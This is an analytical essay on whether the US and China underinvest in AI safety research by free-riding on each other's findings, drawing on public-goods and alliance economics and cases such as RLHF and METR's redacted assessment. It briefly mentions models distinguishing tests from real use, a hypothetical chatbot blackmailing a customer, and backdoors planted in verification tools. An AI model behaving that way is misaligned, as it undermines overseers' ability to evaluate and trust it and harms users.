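# Free-riding on a rival's AI safety research

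## The free-riding argument and its premises

Free-riding, in economics, means benefiting from something without paying a share of its cost. The idea applies to AI safety research when two competing states both need it and each can learn from the other. A government that expects to read its rival's findings has a reason to fund less research itself. If both governments reason this way, they may together do less safety research than would be best for both. Whether this happens depends on several conditions that are easy to leave unstated.

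### Rival states and safety research

The rivalry is mainly between the United States and China. Both are developing general-purpose AI, which the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Armed forces use the same models. The Department of War (2026), as the US defense department now calls itself, ordered in a January strategy memorandum that the latest commercial models reach its users within 30 days of public release. GenAI.mil, the department's generative AI platform, had 80,000 daily users at its launch in December 2025 and 1.5 million in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. Flaws in commercial models can therefore carry over into military systems.

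The US and Chinese governments do talk about AI. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) describes a dialogue in Geneva in May 2024 and an agreement that November to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*).

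Safety research looks for ways to make AI systems less likely to fail, be misused or escape control. One well-established technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers train the first model to score well on those predictions. Another is the dangerous-capability evaluation, in which testers check whether a model could, for example, help a novice make a biological weapon or keep itself running without permission. A third, interpretability, examines the computations inside a neural network to find out what produces its behavior. All three are still unfinished. For instance, Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which makes evaluations less reliable.

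Safety knowledge is the methods and findings that AI safety research produces. A state with this knowledge does not yet have a safe system, because someone still has to run the evaluation or retrain the model. Below, "protection" means the safety knowledge a state can use, both its own and whatever reaches it from the rival.

### How findings cross borders

Published papers are the most visible channel. Bucknall and colleagues note that American and Chinese researchers collaborate with each other more than researchers from any other two countries do. In AI safety, China overtook the United Kingdom in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American researchers, although most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. Co-authorship measures only part of this channel, because anyone can read a published paper.

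Open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are another form of shared knowledge. Other developers can study how such a model behaves, build on any safety training it has had, and use it for protection. Clement Delangue, head of the model-sharing company Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that the safeguards in closed American models had blocked his team when it tried to defend itself against a hack. The team turned to an open Chinese model, as Roytburg (2026) recounts in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. In that case a tool crossed the border rather than a research result, but it gave real protection.

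People who change employers take what they know with them. Microsoft set up a research institute in China in 1998, and its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. That know-how concerned capability, but safety know-how can spread the same way. A former OpenAI employee quoted in the essay *On closed-door AI safety research* said that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally". This may help companies in the same city more than companies on different continents.

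Espionage matters most for findings that their owners withhold. The same essay cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that Google DeepMind had put a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. A spy could obtain such papers before their release, or obtain work that nobody meant to publish.

States sometimes deliberately share safety methods with rivals. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized nuclear detonation. Bucknall and colleagues explain that early versions were simple enough to describe without revealing weapons secrets. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) raises the possibility that Washington will again want to make a competitor safer in its own interest. It favors topics such as incident reporting because technical help could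 also advance Chinese AI capabilities.

The spillover rate, β (beta), is the fraction of one side's safety knowledge that becomes usable by the other through these channels combined. Using a single number is a simplification, since β surely differs between a published evaluation and a classified one, and governments can raise or lower it by choosing what to release.

### The argument in five premises

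With the setting in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. The rival can obtain a state's safety knowledge and put it to use.
2. Each state, when it sets its budget, counts only the part of the benefit that it receives itself.
3. The rival's findings can replace a state's own.
4. The race between the two does not offset this by giving them some other reason to do the research.
5. Each side expects access to the other's findings at the time it sets its budget.

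Therefore each state invests too little in safety research.

The first premise has two parts, and the second is harder to meet, because a paper may be free to read but of little use to a reader who lacks the staff, the computing power or a comparable model.

The second premise concerns whose gains a state counts. If an American method prevents an accident in China, much of the gain is China's, and an American budget office has little reason to count it. How much reason it has depends on the shared-harm fraction, σ (sigma), the part of the damage from one state's AI accident that also falls on its rival. A faulty train-scheduling system harms the country that runs the trains, so σ is near 0. An engineered pathogen spreads, so σ may be near 1. A high σ gives each state a selfish interest in the other's safety, and so a reason to want its findings used abroad. But it also means that each state's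 accidents do a great deal of harm abroad that the state doesn't count.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds the same kind of gap between companies. In the paper's model, a company that supplies a language model to several competing firms may invest too little in safety because the firms do not fully pay it for the gains from its safety work. But competition among those firms generally leads them to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's profit. The same reasoning about gains that the investor does not capture underlies descriptions of AI safety as a global public good, such as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025).

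The third premise, substitution, is more plausible for some kinds of research than others. If a rival has published a good test for whether a model can help build a pathogen, a second such test adds less than the first did. Interpretability may be different, because a finding about one network may be of little use to people who have never studied the inner workings of another. In that case, a rival's progress could make a state's own research more worthwhile.

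The argument includes the fourth premise because competition can also increase safety research. An army wants weapons that work, and a state that fears helping its enemy may keep its findings secret, which forces the enemy to do its own research. Models of AI races mostly focus on the opposite pressure, toward cutting safety. The fifth premise is about timing, since a government that learns of a rival's discovery after spending its own research money cannot have cut its budget in response.

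### Two meanings of "too little"

The conclusion could refer to crowding out or underprovision. Crowding out means that a state does less research than it would if nothing spilled over. Underprovision means that research falls short of what would be best for both states together.

Suppose two identical states would each do 90 units of safety research if no findings crossed the border. If half of each state's knowledge becomes usable by the other (β = 1/2), and each wants as much protection as before and no more, each can cut its research to 60 units, because its own 60 plus half of the rival's 60 comes to 90. Crowding out is then 30 units per state. If the best amount, counting the gains to both states, is 80 units each, underprovision is 20 units per state. Even the best joint plan in this example has each state doing less than the 90 units it would do alone, because each unit now benefits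 both countries.

Neither quantity implies that accidents have become more common. In the example, research has fallen by a third, yet each state has the same protection it would have had without spillover. The two states miss out on an improvement, because protection would be 120 if each did 80 units of research. Accidents also depend on what a state does with its knowledge. A poorly protected state may have few accidents if it keeps AI out of its weapons. Better methods may also lead a well protected state to deploy faster and more capable systems, a response known as risk compensation, and so lose some or all of the gain.

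Underprovision can also occur without any crowding out. If β is 0, crowding out is 0 by definition. But if σ is above 0, each state still ignores the damage its accidents do to the other, and so does less safety research than would be best for the pair, even though neither is free-riding on the other's findings. Underprovision can arise simply because each state ignores its rival's gains, even when the three conditions for crowding out (access, substitution and expectation) do not all hold.

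### Racing and indifference

A state may neglect safety research for reasons unrelated to its rival's findings. It may be racing, and cut safety research because every researcher and chip it moves to that work reduces its lead. Or it may think the danger is small.

The Department of War's memorandum is a clear case of racing. It tells the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning that a system does not fully do what people intend. It groups test and evaluation with the policies that inhibit rapid fielding, and it sets up a board that can waive non-statutory requirements. This reasoning would be the same if China published no safety research. The memorandum is also weak evidence about how much safety research the United States does, because it concerns how carefully the department applies safety knowledge.

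Companies face a similar pressure. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argued that competition could lead AI companies to underinvest in safety, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes the fear that if one firm slows down, a rival will press ahead. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) splits the pressure to race into the discounting of future harm, the hazard that one firm's speed imposes on others, and the contest to win. The hazard to others corresponds roughly to σ and would remain if there were no prize for coming first.

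Indifference is harder to identify because public statements are a poor guide to what a government believes. Roytburg reports that on September 24, 2026, President Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the handling of "super intelligence" exactly where it was, adding "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" The same week, his treasury secretary proposed that the United States and China notify each other of AI incidents that bear on national security.

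One way to tell the motives apart is by what would lead a government to fund more safety research. A free-rider would do so if it lost access to its rival's findings, and a racer would if the rival slowed down. An indifferent government would do so only if it changed its mind about the danger. Governments probably combine all three motives, so low spending alone is very weak evidence of free-riding.

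### Who has made the argument

The most developed AI version of the argument concerns companies. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) asks whether compulsory insurance would make the developers of the most advanced AI more careful, and argues in passing that they probably supply too little safety research. Safety research mostly yields intangible assets such as algorithms, and economists find that these spill over more often than other assets. Exploratory research is also a fixed, upfront cost. A company that bears the whole cost and keeps only part of the return will do less research than it should.

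Trout limits the conclusion to exploratory work. Companies have refined RLHF extensively without outside help, whereas interpretability, dangerous-capability evaluation and methods for controlling untrustworthy systems are young fields with much left to discover. Trout infers the undersupply from these features and does not measure it. Trout cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have more or much more priority, but the result would be the same if racing, rather than free-riding, were the cause, and Trout brings it up in discussing the race for market share. Studies of a comparable question, whether competition reduces spending on pollution control, have contradicted one another.

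Trout uses the term "free-rider problem" differently, to describe a problem with the industry's shared reputation. An accident at one developer could discredit them all, as the 1979 Three Mile Island reactor accident discredited American nuclear power, so a careless company benefits from its competitors' care. This problem is closer to shared harm than to shared knowledge. The proposed remedy is a specialized insurer that covers the main developers and does safety research for all of them. It requires a government that can compel membership, and no such authority exists over both the United States and China.

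A second version, familiar from online forums, predicts that AI companies will share safety research but underinvest in it. When a company's chatbot fails at a task, a competitor can easily win the customer by showing that its own succeeds. But if the chatbot blackmails a customer, the competitor cannot easily show that its own is safer, because such failures are rare, and the customer may give up on AI altogether. A company therefore loses little by sharing safety methods and gains from a healthier industry. Since much of the benefit goes to its competitors, however, it will spend too little on finding those methods. Critics reply that customers can see the results of some safety work, especially work that stops a model from refusing harmless requests, and that companies compete on it.

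The evidence on sharing is mixed. *On closed-door AI safety research* quotes Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, who wrote in 2025 that most of the company's safety work goes unpublished, and Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, who said that most of its research on existential risk is published. The essay, which is speculative in places, also reverses the free-riding argument, suggesting that secrecy has an upside because a company that cannot read its competitors' work has to pay for its own safety team.

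Neither version of the argument about companies applies to states without changes. Rival states do not share customers who might lose faith in AI as a whole, so their motive for sharing safety research would have to be preventing harm that crosses borders. They also have a reason for secrecy that ordinary companies mostly lack, because a method that makes a rival's military AI more dependable may make it a better weapon.

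Trout and the forum writers leave that problem aside, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) applies the argument to countries. It argues that countries benefit when others restrict dangerous AI capabilities but prefer to keep their own development advantages, which produces "systematic underinvestment in safety" relative to the social optimum. The free-riding it describes is on other countries' restraint, which is separate from safety research because a country can do either without the other.

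## What safety knowledge a rival can obtain and use

The free-riding argument is based on the premise that a rival can obtain and use a state's safety knowledge. How far this is true depends on the kind of knowledge and on what its owner does with it. Two terms from economics help separate these two factors.

A good is non-rival if one party's use leaves as much for everyone else. This sense of "rival" is unrelated to rivalry between states. A good is excludable if its owner can stop others from using it. Combining the two properties gives four kinds of good, with examples from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

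| | Excludable | Non-excludable |
|---|---|---|
| Rival | Private good: an oil reserve | Common good: ocean fish stocks |
| Non-rival | Club good: satellite networks, academic journals | Public good: a stable climate, the eradication of a disease |

Safety knowledge is almost always non-rival. If a Chinese laboratory adopts an American method for training models to refuse dangerous requests, the Americans can still use it. Excludability varies. A method that a company shares with only a few partners is a club good, but it becomes a public good if the company posts it online. Posting is hard to undo because the company cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

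The spillover rate, β, is therefore partly a choice. Each state chooses how much of its own knowledge gets out, but its rival mostly decides how much comes in, apart from what spies and departing employees bring. Governments do not fully control the outflow either, since companies do much of the research and largely decide what to publish.

### If the owner can withhold it

An economist might object that the usual explanation of why people underpay for public goods doesn't apply to safety research, because research can be kept secret and anything excludable is by definition not a public good. A secret method is indeed not a public good, and a rival that cannot obtain it cannot free-ride on it.

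Free-riding, however, requires only that the rival actually gets the knowledge. A government that expects an American company to publish a method next year can wait for the paper, even though the company could keep the method secret. The objection shows that safety knowledge does not spill over automatically, but how strong it is depends on how much owners actually withhold.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative instead separates a core good, such as safe and controllable AI systems, from the tools that help provide it, such as technical standards. Countries may withhold the tools for strategic advantage, but they cannot exclude others from the benefits of fewer AI disasters. This keeps the public-good label but changes the argument. If safer American systems make a pandemic less likely, China gains even if it never sees the research behind them. That gain depends on the shared-harm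 fraction, σ, and not on β. It can cause underprovision, but it gives Chinese researchers no findings to use in place of their own.

Secrecy can reduce free-riding, but it can also lead to duplicated research. One state's use of a finding doesn't stop the owner from using it. If the owner withholds the finding, the other state may have to pay to discover it again.

### The public-good account of AI safety

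The Initiative's paper, whose co-authors include researchers at Tsinghua and Shanghai Jiao Tong universities, argues that nations, companies and research institutions may all free-ride on one another's safety measures. It supports the claim by analogy, mainly with climate change and the shortages of medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic, and offers no data on safety spending. "Safety measures" is also a broader category than safety research. It includes delaying a model's release, for example, which produces nothing a rival can download.

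The paper also describes how the public-good label could backfire. Companies may do less safety work if governments expect them to pay the full cost of their safety advances and then give them away. A company would then lose the return on its own findings, whether or not its competitors' findings were useful to it.

The paper does, however, give a reason why free-riding might not stop safety research. The Initiative borrows the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for actors with enough resources and enough to gain that they will supply a public good whatever others contribute. Great powers might be in this position on AI safety, for instance when they enforce standards that mainly serve themselves. If the United States were such a state, it would fund safety research even if China did none, but only as much as suited the United States, without counting China's gains. The Initiative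 adds that great powers acting separately may also intensify the race and so lose some of the benefit.

### Four kinds of safety knowledge

The following estimates of β are rough judgments, not measurements.

For published training methods, β is high. A paper on a method such as RLHF, which trains a model on people's preferences, describes the steps, and a competent laboratory can repeat them on its own model with its own data. Some of the value is lost because papers leave out details. The estimate covers only methods that their owners chose to publish, so it is too high for training methods as a whole.

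General software for evaluating AI models spreads easily. Bucknall and colleagues cite Inspect, from the UK government's AI safety institute, and Project Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation. They think that sharing such frameworks would probably expose nothing sensitive. Tests of whether a model can help make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons spread less easily, because the test materials may themselves contain sensitive knowledge. Unlike most safety knowledge, test sets can also become less useful when shared. Once the questions circulate, they can end up in a model's training data, and its score then partly reflects memory, so a laboratory has a reason to withhold its best questions even from friendly laboratories.

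Some techniques work only with one model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. An example is a probe, a small classifier that reads activity inside a network and flags signs of, say, deception. A developer fits the probe to one network. The same position in a different network carries different information, so the probe is useless there and its β is close to 0. A rival can still learn the method for building probes, as it can any other training method. If both states run the same open model, the probe works for both and β is higher. For a rival to use a probe built for a closed model, the owner would also have to hand over the weights, and with them the model's capabilities.

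Classified assurance data consists of test records and failure reports meant to show that a military system is fit for use. β is near 0 because each side guards this material closely. An enemy who learned that a targeting system fails in fog could wait for fog to attack. Because the data describes one weapon, a stolen copy would probably do more to help the thief defeat that weapon than to make the thief's own systems safer. The simple nuclear locks that the United States described to the Soviet Union were an exception.

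A state's overall β is the average of these rates, weighted by how much of each kind of safety knowledge it produces. Suppose, with invented figures, that published training methods make up 40% of a state's safety knowledge, evaluations 30%, techniques tied to one model 20% and classified data 10%, and that their rates are 0.8, 0.4, 0.1 and 0. The overall rate is then 0.46. If the state stops publishing half of its training methods and none of the withheld methods leak, the rate falls to 0.30, even though the state does as much research as before.

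### Which areas rivals could share

Bucknall and colleagues ask where rival states could cooperate on technical safety without much danger to themselves. They consider four risks. Joint work might advance dangerous capabilities in general, help the rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by planting a hidden weakness in shared software.

Verification and protocols are the easier areas for rivals to cooperate on. Verification means checking claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it. Checking a claim teaches the other side little about how to build a better system, but inspectors in a data center might learn about its security, and a participant might plant a backdoor that lets it fake compliance. Developing the tools in the open, with rewards for finding flaws, would reduce the risk of a backdoor.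 Protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, mostly record what everyone already knows.

Infrastructure and evaluations are harder to share safely. A computing cluster built for safety experiments could also train harmful systems. Evaluators try to draw out a model's best performance, and the techniques they use can also improve the model. For example, telling a language model to "think step by step" raised its performance on many tasks, and some developers later wrote the instruction into their products. Bucknall and colleagues do not advise against cooperation in these areas, and they see much less difficulty in testing for problems such as false or biased content.

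Their ranking rests on reasoning about risks, and they leave the benefits for others to study. This matters here because the areas safest to share may be the ones where free-riding is least likely. Agreeing with a rival on a definition of "incident", for example, would hardly let a government cut its research budget. Methods for making a model behave well would save it much more work, and their owners have more reason to guard them.

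### Methods that improve both safety and capability

Safety measures often need advanced capabilities or help to produce them, so a state that shares one may share the other. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative calls this the "safety-capability paradox". It lists safety work that developers can separate from capability, including tools that detect harmful output, incident procedures, shutdown mechanisms and access controls. It also lists work that they cannot easily separate, including improvements in reliability and methods for supervising systems that are hard for people to check. Evaluation is on both lists, because the Initiative treats testing protocols as separable but not evaluation frameworks that need sophisticated AI reasoning.

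RLHF is the standard example of a safety method that no one can publish without also sharing its commercial benefits. According to *On closed-door AI safety research*, researchers intended it as a way to make models do what people want, and it went on to make chatbots practical and AI companies profitable. People tend to prefer answers that follow their instructions and answers that do no harm, and training rewards the model for both at once.

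Some safety methods, such as RLHF, also make a product more appealing to customers, which has opposing effects on β. A rival is more likely to use a published version of such a method because it wants a product that people will pay for, and it gains some safety as a result. It would not have this commercial reason to use a method that only prevented rare disasters. However, the owner has more reason to withhold the latest version, since releasing it would strengthen a competitor. The basic recipe for RLHF has spread widely, but a company can still keep its preference data and refinements private.

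A safety method may also produce different behavior when a rival uses it. RLHF trains a model toward whatever its raters prefer, so a Chinese company that borrows the method from an American one will get a model that suits Chinese raters. The two sets of raters would presumably agree that a model shouldn't help build a bomb, but they might disagree about which political topics it should avoid.

RLHF is also weak support for the free-riding argument, because companies had a commercial reason to develop it whatever their competitors published. Safety research without a commercial benefit is a better test. For the same reason, a state's spending on RLHF is a poor guide to how much it cares about safety. It is most reasonable to count only the reduction in failures, misuse and loss of control as protection, and to treat the gain in usefulness as a separate benefit to the rival.

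### What AI companies withhold

The evidence that AI companies hold back safety research is mostly anecdotal. Besides the accounts by former and current OpenAI staff, *On closed-door AI safety research* reports public relations concerns as a reason for not publishing. It also gives less suspicious reasons, such as the effort of writing a paper, the danger that others will misuse the results, and the risk of contaminating training data. The reasons matter for β because they affect which results go unpublished. A rival misses little if these are mostly minor, but if companies hold back their best work, β is much lower than a count of papers would suggest.

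A better documented case concerns evidence about risk rather than a safety technique. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, examined how far AI was speeding up research at the American company Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, though they could freely share their main conclusions about risk. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers, so in this case the link between safety and capability led to secrecy.

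The episode also shows how a company can disclose information selectively. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so the company gives evaluators deep access and has them publish reasoned conclusions. But even this worries AI companies, which feared that evaluators might carry proprietary information to competitors, according to people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). One safeguard under discussion would bar evaluators from working at two companies at the same time. Another source told Reuters that the information outsiders need to judge a model's risk can overlap with what companies regard as crucial intellectual property.

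In November a committee of the British House of Commons asked for the full METR report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, declined and accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, asked the same day for a confidential copy. If Anthropic will not show the material to a parliamentary committee in a friendly country, China is unlikely to get it except by theft. Anyone can read METR's finding that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate. That might alarm a rival government, but the government could not learn from it how to make a system safer.

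Companies also share safety knowledge within closed groups. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose six members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 the Forum announced a voluntary arrangement for sharing information among members. Few details are public. Safety knowledge shared this way is a club good, available only to members, and all the members are American. Felstead mainly worries that companies avoid closer cooperation because they fear antitrust law, even where the fear is unfounded. A legal safe harbor could therefore raise spillover among American companies without changing β between the two states.

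The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative expects secrecy about safety findings to be temporary, because AI researchers have traditionally posted papers and code for anyone to use. The redactions and embargoes suggest that this tradition is weakening at the leading companies, but they do not show that it has ended. The METR case also concerned evidence about the speed of AI progress, which is more sensitive than most safety findings.

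### Crash data as a competitive edge

Makers of self-driving vehicles are a useful comparison because researchers have asked them why they do not share crash data. *My Precious Crash Data* (Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews from 2023 with twelve people at twelve organizations about records of crashes and near-crashes. All twelve saw benefits in sharing, yet companies rarely share more than regulators require. One interviewee thought it wasteful that so many companies' cars drive around the San Francisco Bay Area collecting the same data.

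The interviewees worried mainly that sharing data would reveal how a company defines a dangerous event, how it builds its machine learning systems, where its vehicles fail and who might be legally responsible. They saw privacy and technical difficulty as lesser obstacles, since most companies already blur faces and tools exist for handling large volumes of data. Deciding what to look for also takes a lot of work. One interviewee's team had learned to search for a person lying on the ground as a sign that a vehicle had hit a cyclist or motorcyclist. Another's company employed 600 to 700 people to label data. The interviewees agreed that road safety is a public good, but they treated the knowledge of how to achieve it as private property.

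The interviews also leave unclear whether outsiders would use the data if they had it. Most interviewees said that public datasets mattered little to their daily design work. But those datasets mostly record ordinary driving, so the low use may reflect poor data more than any difficulty in learning from others.

The researchers recruited this small sample through their professional networks, and it records what employees believe, which may differ from what their companies would do if the incentives changed. The evidence also comes from an industry in which safety is a large part of the product. A car that crashes less is plainly a better car, but customers cannot easily tell which chatbot is less likely to contribute to a catastrophe. The comparison therefore fits AI reliability better than it fits research on rare disasters. It may fit military AI best, since a weapon's failures are among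 the things its owner most wants to hide.

Interviewees did see ways to cooperate without handing over data. One company was working on federated learning, in which several organizations improve a common model, each using its own private records. Sandhaus and colleagues also recall that Volvo gave up its patent on the original safety belt so that anyone could copy it, which has reportedly saved millions of lives. A competitor who copied the belt learned nothing about the rest of the car. In AI safety research, a procedure for reporting incidents is more like the belt, because sharing it reveals little about the model, while a record of where a model fails is more like the crash data.

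## Why states underpay for a shared good

Suppose that Chinese and American laboratories can immediately use all of each other's safety findings, so the spillover rate β is 1. No pair of rivals behaves like this, but the case isolates the second premise, that a state setting its budget counts only the benefit it receives itself. Economists call this case the voluntary provision of a public good.

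### How much each state pays

In 1954, the economist Paul Samuelson set out the condition for the best amount of a public good. Because the good is non-rival, one more unit is worth buying as long as its combined value to all users covers its cost. A state deciding alone counts only the value to itself, so it stops buying sooner.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two states do R units of safety research in total, that each unit costs 1, and that the chance of an AI catastrophe is e^(−R). This makes catastrophe certain if neither state does any research, which is unrealistic but keeps the arithmetic simple. A catastrophe would cause a loss of L_1 = 10 for state 1 and L_2 = 8 for state 2, so state i's expected loss is L_i × e^(−R).

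State 1 gains from more research as long as 10e^(−R) is above 1, which holds until R = ln 10 = 2.30, when the risk is 10%. State 2 gains only until R = ln 8 = 2.08. If the two began by splitting the cost of 2.30 units, state 2 would cut back because its last unit was worth only 0.80 to it. State 1 would make up the difference, and this would continue until state 1 paid for everything.

For the two states together, more research is worth its cost as long as 18e^(−R) is above 1. The best total is therefore ln 18 = 2.89 units, which brings the risk down to 5.6%. Acting separately, the states do 0.59 units less than this.

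State 2 free-rides completely here. It does no research, but would do 2.08 units if nothing spilled over. Spillover leaves neither state less safe. Without it, state 1 would face a risk of 10% and state 2 a risk of 12.5%, and together they would do 4.38 units of research. With it, both face a risk of 10% and the total is 2.30 units.

State 2 pays nothing because the illustration assumes that a state's willingness to pay for safety does not depend on how much money it has left for other things. In *On the private provision of public goods*, Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986) analyzed a more general model in which it does, and in which several parties may contribute at once. Under weak assumptions the model has a single equilibrium, meaning one set of contributions in which no party wants to change its own. A small transfer of wealth between contributors leaves total contributions unchanged.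 If the United States and China were both paying for common safety research, a modest American grant to China would therefore not raise the total, because China would increase its research spending by the amount of the grant and the United States would cut its own by the same amount.

### Why the larger party pays more

Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, used this reasoning to explain a familiar American complaint that NATO's smaller members spend too little on defense. Deterrence protects every ally, and protecting one more usually costs little. They call an ally "large" if it puts a higher absolute value on the common defense, whether because it is rich, near the enemy or more afraid. In equilibrium, a large ally's share of the cost exceeds its share of the benefit. In the illustration, state 1 receives 56% of the benefit and pays all of the cost. The imbalance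 shrinks, though it does not vanish, once budgets matter, because an ally that has already given up a lot for defense is less willing to give up more.

Looking back on the paper, Zeckhauser found the same pattern in OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, whose members all benefit from a high oil price. When OPEC had to cut production to keep the price up, Saudi Arabia, its biggest producer, cut disproportionately.

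In this theory, a state gains by caring less about the shared good, or by seeming to. A government that thinks AI catastrophe is unlikely counts as "small" however big its economy, and its rival will do more of the research. Because a state can pretend to be unconcerned, free-riding is even harder to tell from indifference.

Olson and Zeckhauser found one exception to the pattern of unequal burdens. In an all-out war, a state may want so much more defense than in peacetime that it spends no less when its allies spend more. Britain, for example, kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 while the United States mobilized. A government that came to fear AI as much as an all-out war might read all of its rival's findings and still not cut its own safety research. The two states together would still do too little, because each would ignore the value of its research to the other.

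As a remedy, Olson and Zeckhauser recommended dividing the cost of each additional unit in proportion to the benefit. If state 1 paid five ninths of each unit and state 2 paid four ninths, both would want exactly 2.89 units. But state 2 would refuse, because its payment plus its remaining expected loss would total 1.73, compared with 0.80 when it free-rides. An agreement can leave both states better off than free-riding does only if state 2 pays for between 0.14 and 0.36 of the 2.89 units. That is at most an eighth of the total cost, though state 2 would receive 44% of the benefit.

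### When efforts do not add up

The argument so far assumes that a unit of research is worth the same whoever does it. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding*, which builds on work the economist Jack Hirshleifer published in 1983, compares this case with two others. Suppose a city depends on walls for its defense. In the total-effort case, which is the one assumed so far, the city's safety depends on the sum of all the builders' work. In the weakest-link case, the enemy attacks the lowest point of the wall, so safety depends on the builder who does the least. In the best-shot case, the city has several walls and only the highest matters.

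The illustration gives different answers in the three cases.

| What determines the risk | What the states do | Risk | Best for both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | State 1 does 2.30, state 2 does nothing | 10% | 2.89 in total, risk 5.6% |
| Weakest link | Each does up to 2.08 | 12.5% at best | 2.20 each, risk 11.1% |
| Best shot | One state does everything | 10% if state 1 pays, 12.5% if state 2 pays | 2.89 by one state, risk 5.6% |

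In the weakest-link case free-riding disappears, because a state that does less raises its own risk, and the other's effort cannot make up for it. State 1 would like more than 2.08 units but gains nothing by going further alone. Underprovision nearly disappears too, and Varian shows that it disappears entirely when the states are identical. The danger is poor coordination, because neither state gains by doing more than the other, so every common level from 0 to 2.08 is an equilibrium. Varian considers the highest level the most likely because everyone prefers it, but two governments that distrust each other could get stuck at a lower one.

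The weakest-link case also gives a state a selfish reason to help its rival. When both states provide 2.08 units, one more unit from each would be worth 1.25 to state 1 and cost it 1, so state 1 would pay up to a quarter of the cost of state 2's next unit. The United States had a similar reason to describe its nuclear locks to the Soviet Union.

Some safety problems resemble weakest-link problems because the harm crosses borders and comes from whichever country is less careful. If terrorists can get help with an engineered pathogen from either country's models, they will use the ones with worse safeguards. But the weak link is often how well a country uses safety methods, not how much research it does. When all knowledge is shared, a state that does no research can still apply what its rival has found. Research becomes a weakest-link problem only where each state has to do its own, as with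 the probes that work on a single model.

Safety work that accumulates is closer to a total-effort good. When laboratories in both countries look for flaws in the same open model, each new flaw adds to the list, whoever finds it. Dangerous-capability tests are closer to a best-shot good, because a second test adds little to the first. A breakthrough in detecting deception, if one is possible, would also be closer to best shot.

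For best shot, Varian concludes that the party with the most to gain relative to its cost will pay, as in the total-effort case. But the illustration has a second equilibrium, in which state 2 pays. If state 2 does 2.08 units, state 1 will accept the remaining 12.5% risk, at an expected loss of 1.25, rather than redo the whole job to a higher standard at a total cost of 3.30. Either state may therefore end up paying, and since each would prefer that the other did, both may wait.

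Timing can make matters worse even when efforts add up. Suppose that, before state 2 decided, state 1 could publicly commit to doing no safety research. State 2 would then pay for 2.08 units, state 1 would save its money, and the risk would rise from 10% to 12.5%. In the illustration, state 1 would prefer this outcome unless it had about 4.6 times as much at stake as state 2. Varian's general result is that moving in turn never leads to more effort than moving at the same time, and sometimes leads to less. Governments find such commitments hard to make, though, because next year's budget can undo this year's.

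### Evidence from military alliances

Economists have tested the theory most often on defense spending. Olson and Zeckhauser ranked 14 NATO members by national income and by the percentage of it that they spent on defense in 1964. The United States came first on both lists, spending 9.0% of its income on defense, and Luxembourg came last on both, spending 1.7%. The rank correlation was 0.49, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. Portugal was an exception, with the second smallest economy and the second highest percentage, 7.7%. Olson and Zeckhauser mention Portugal's fight against the independence movement in Angola as an example of military spending that serves a purely national goal.

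Their best evidence comes from comparing two kinds of NATO spending. Each country paid for its own forces, but the allies split the cost of common pipelines and supply depots by agreed percentages. The theory implies that larger countries should pay a disproportionate share of the cost of forces but not of the shared facilities. For the facilities, the correlation between a country's size and its contribution relative to income was −0.54, so smaller countries tended to give a larger share of their income. This fits the theory, although the smaller countries also had other reasons to pay, because the facilities stood in continental Europe and eventually became the property of the host country.

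Later researchers have doubted the link between an ally's size and its military spending. Plümper and Neumayer (2015), in *Free-riding in alliances*, note that the United States had troops and interests worldwide, so it might have spent more than Denmark even without NATO. They also cite earlier work in which the correlation between size and spending fell to 0.099 by 1975. Their own test uses growth in spending, which should depend less on such standing differences. For 12 smaller allies from 1956 to 1988, they estimated how each country's military spending responded to growth in American spending, and to growth in Soviet spending when it was growing faster than American spending. They counted a country as a free-rider if the two responses added up to less than one for one.

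Every ally except Portugal was a free-rider by this definition, but the degree of free-riding was almost uncorrelated with the size of the economy (0.10). Geography mattered more. With Portugal excluded, allies that bordered a Warsaw Pact country, or were separated from one by less than 150 miles of sea, free-rode less.

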